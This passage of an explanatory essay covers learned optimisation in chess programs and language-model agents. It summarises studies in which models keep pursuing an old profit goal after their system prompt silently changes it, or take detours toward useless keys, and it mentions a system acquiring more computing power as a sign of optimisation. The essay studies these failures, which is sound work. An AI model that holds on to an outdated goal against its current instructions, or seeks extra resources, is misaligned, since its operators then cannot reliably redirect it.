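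Whole games gave a similar result. In ordinary chess, the transformer rated 115 points above a weakened Stockfish (level 2 of 20), but in Chess960 it rated 124 points below the same opponent. On Lichess, however, where many of its opponents were people, its ratings for the two games were almost equal, at 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on memorized openings, so shuffling the pieces handicaps both sides.

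The last test changed the aim of the game. In the variant Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. The transformer finished last, behind five weakened versions of the engine Fairy-Stockfish. It won 31 of 250 games as White and 45 of 250 as Black. (The paper's text gives 76 wins as Black, but its results table shows that this is the total for both colors.) Its wins as Black are weak evidence that it adapted to the new aim, since capturing pieces is usually good in ordinary chess too. The missing king was the only indication of the new aim in the model's input.

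A search adapts to a new aim only if someone can give it one. Ordinary Stockfish searches, but it couldn't play Horde because its programmers built in checkmate as the aim. Mészáros and colleagues had to use a version that supports other chess variants.

### When losing becomes the aim

To see what a new aim requires, suppose White now wants to get checkmated as soon as possible, while Black still plays to win. White has opened with pawn to f3, and Black has replied with pawn to e5. White has 19 legal moves. One of them, pawn to g4, lets Black checkmate immediately with queen to h4.

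Let $z$ be 1 if White wins, −1 if Black wins and 0 if the game is unfinished. A search two plies deep looks at each move $w$ by White and each reply $b$ by Black, fewer than 600 positions in all. Its old and new instructions are

$$\text{old: } \max_w \min_b\, z(w,b) \qquad\qquad \text{new: } \min_w \min_b\, z(w,b).$$

Under both instructions, pawn to g4 scores −1 and every other move scores 0. The program avoids pawn to g4 under the old instruction and chooses it under the new one. The new instruction only replaces "max" with "min" in White's step, so the rules of chess and the prediction of Black's replies stay the same. Reversing the sign of $z$ for both players would be a mistake, because the program would then predict that Black avoids giving checkmate.

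Unlike a search program, a distilled policy has no separate instruction to win that a developer could change, because the aim of winning exists only in its trained parameters. Choosing its least probable move would not reliably lose the game, because training on the best moves does little to teach the network to rank the bad ones. A move that loses a pawn and a move that loses the game may both have probabilities close to zero. To make the policy play to lose, the developer would have to retrain it, either on searches that aim to lose or by rewarding it for losing.

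A network that scores every legal move, like the original ChessBench transformer, is easier to redirect. The program around it can choose the move with the lowest score instead of the highest, and pawn to g4 should have a predicted chance of winning near zero.

MCTS with learned networks causes a less obvious problem, because the policy decides which moves the search tries. Suppose the policy gives pawn to g4 a probability of 0.001, and White's other moves have an average value of 0.1 under the new aim. With the constant $c$ at 1.5 and untried moves starting at a value of 0, the search won't try pawn to g4 until the exploration bonus exceeds 0.1:

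$$1.5 \times 0.001 \times \sqrt{N} > 0.1, \quad\text{so}\quad N > 4{,}400.$$

If the search is changed to aim at losing but the policy still proposes moves meant to win, a search with AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 simulations would miss a way to lose that takes a single move.

If Black also wants to lose, the learned values become wrong too, because they are based on Black giving checkmate when possible. Reversing them doesn't help much, because an extra queen could be an advantage both in ordinary chess and when both sides want to lose. Chess composers have long written "selfmate" problems, in which White forces an unwilling Black to give checkmate, and White often needs powerful pieces to do it.

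| Program | Only White wants to lose | Both want to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | Retrain it | Retrain it |
| Lookup of move values | Choose the lowest value | Retrain the values |
| Search to the end of the game | Reverse White's choices | Reverse both players' choices |
| MCTS with learned networks | Reverse White's choices, and retrain the policy or search longer | Reverse both players' choices and retrain both networks |

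Only a search that runs to the end of the game can adapt completely to a new aim without retraining, and chess is far too large for such a search. Any practical search depends on what it learned under the old aim.

Retraining would also be unnecessary if the policy took its goal as an input. A developer could train one network on both games, with a marker for which one it is playing, and it might then switch immediately without searching. Language models also take goals as input, because people state them in the prompt. Switching to a new goal shows that a system can take a goal as input. Only a goal unlike any in training would test whether the system can work out what to do.

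### Language models given a new goal

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had language models manage a simulated stock portfolio, with messages that pushed them toward a competing goal. For 15 steps, the goal in the *system prompt* (the model's standing instructions) was to maximize profit. The researchers then changed the goal to minimizing carbon emissions, without announcing the change, and ran the model for 10 more steps.

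Without written reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B consistently kept pursuing profit. Sonnet 4.5 usually switched when it reasoned, and the GPT and Gemini models reliably did. Reasoning evidently helped Sonnet, but it isn't necessary for every model, because Gemini 2.5 Flash switched without it. Menon and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models that failed had overlooked the edit or had followed their own earlier actions.

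A different test suggests that a model can identify the right goal without fully acting on it. Menon and colleagues first had a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, manage the portfolio, with a temporary goal of reducing emissions and then a final goal of profit. It failed to switch goals properly, and stronger models then took over. Most of them correctly identified profit as the current goal and invested new money accordingly, but they didn't sell the low-emission stocks they had inherited, although their instructions covered the whole budget. After the longest temporary phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten steps.

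Models likely keep pursuing an old goal partly because they imitate the preceding text. In the earlier experiments that this study extends, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, found that models strayed further from their final goal the longer they had pursued a temporary one. They linked this to a growing tendency to continue patterns in the text. On this account, the old goal persists in the record of past actions, whereas a rat's habit persists in what the rat learned over many trials. Better instructions reduced the drift, and the best agent they tested kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens.

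In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B on navigating grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid did not significantly change its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, it collected the key and reached the goal every time.

The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward the key. In another grid, with two equally short routes, it took the one with a useless key 67.3% of the time, while an indifferent agent would do so about 50% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the stated goal did not always suppress this association. The 2021 agent that collected too many keys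 made a similar mistake, but this model mostly followed its goal, and the learned response caused only occasional detours.

A wrong move doesn't always indicate a wrong goal. Arghal and colleagues trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations, which produced a blurry map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on that map, so many errors may have come from mistaken beliefs about the grid. However, changing the activations in a single layer didn't reliably change the model's moves, so it's unclear whether the model uses the map in the form the probe recovers.

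### Searching only when it matters

The forum post *Some Nuance on Learned Optimisation in the Real World* argues that acting by search alone takes too much computation in a rich environment, so real agents, including people, rely on learned responses most of the time and search only for some decisions. Language models that sometimes reason and sometimes answer at once fit this description. Real agents also use search for local aims. For example, someone might plan a trip from London to Edinburgh without having a single goal that all their plans serve.

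If that is right, the average decision is a poor guide to the risk. Suppose an agent searches on one decision in 100. A random sample of 100 decisions then has a 37% chance of containing no search ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$). The agent is also unlikely to search at random. By Keramati and colleagues' formula, planning is worthwhile when an agent is uncertain and a better choice would gain a lot, as in many unfamiliar, high-stakes situations. One search can also determine a long series of later actions, as when Paglieri and colleagues' agent wrote a plan and then followed it for many steps.

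Millidge expects advanced AI to be a mostly amortized hybrid. If he is right, the reassuring part of his argument applies to most of what such a system does, but less to the decisions for which it searches. Learned responses may still shape those decisions by determining when the system searches, which goal it searches for and which options it considers. They can also override the result of the search, as Leela's final layers did when they discarded winning sacrifices, so checking the objective of the search is necessary but not sufficient.

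A comment on the same post proposes a practical test: treat a system as an optimizer if assuming it has a goal predicts original strategies that its past behavior doesn't, such as acquiring more computing power to find a better solution. Describing a policy as minimizing something is worthless on its own, because any policy can be described that way mathematically. The CoinRun agent fails this test because "it goes right" predicts its behavior about as well as any goal would.

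### A short description can be expensive to run

One version of the compression argument concerns goals. A competent policy involves a huge number of responses, but "do whatever achieves this outcome" describes them all in a few words. If training is biased toward simple solutions, it should therefore produce a policy that pursues the outcome.

A description doesn't produce any actions until something works out what it implies. The rules of chess and the instruction to win fit on a page, but following them literally means running Shannon's exhaustive search. Under a fixed limit on computation, a preference for simplicity can only apply to programs that finish in time. In the earlier maze example, the search program was half as long as the table but took about a million steps instead of 1,024. A limit of 10,000 steps would therefore rule out the search program and leave the table.

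An accurate description of a policy's behavior also doesn't establish what program the policy runs. "It is trying to win" may be the best short account of what a distilled chess policy does, and an observer can use it to predict the policy's moves. But the network doesn't have to contain that account, just as a plant doesn't have to represent the light it grows toward. The account stops predicting the moves in situations where it doesn't match what the network computes, such as when losing becomes the aim.

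Simplicity does not favor the developer's intended goal. In CoinRun, "go right" fitted the original training levels as well as "get the coin" did, and it was probably easier to learn because the agent didn't have to find the coin. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favor substitute goals that rely on simpler features or give the agent more frequent feedback.

Limits on computation are thus a good reason not to expect a network to derive all its behavior from a distant outcome in one pass. They are a much weaker reason to rule out simpler kinds of steering, because a rule such as "fly toward red ground" is short and takes so little computation that the limits don't keep training from finding it.
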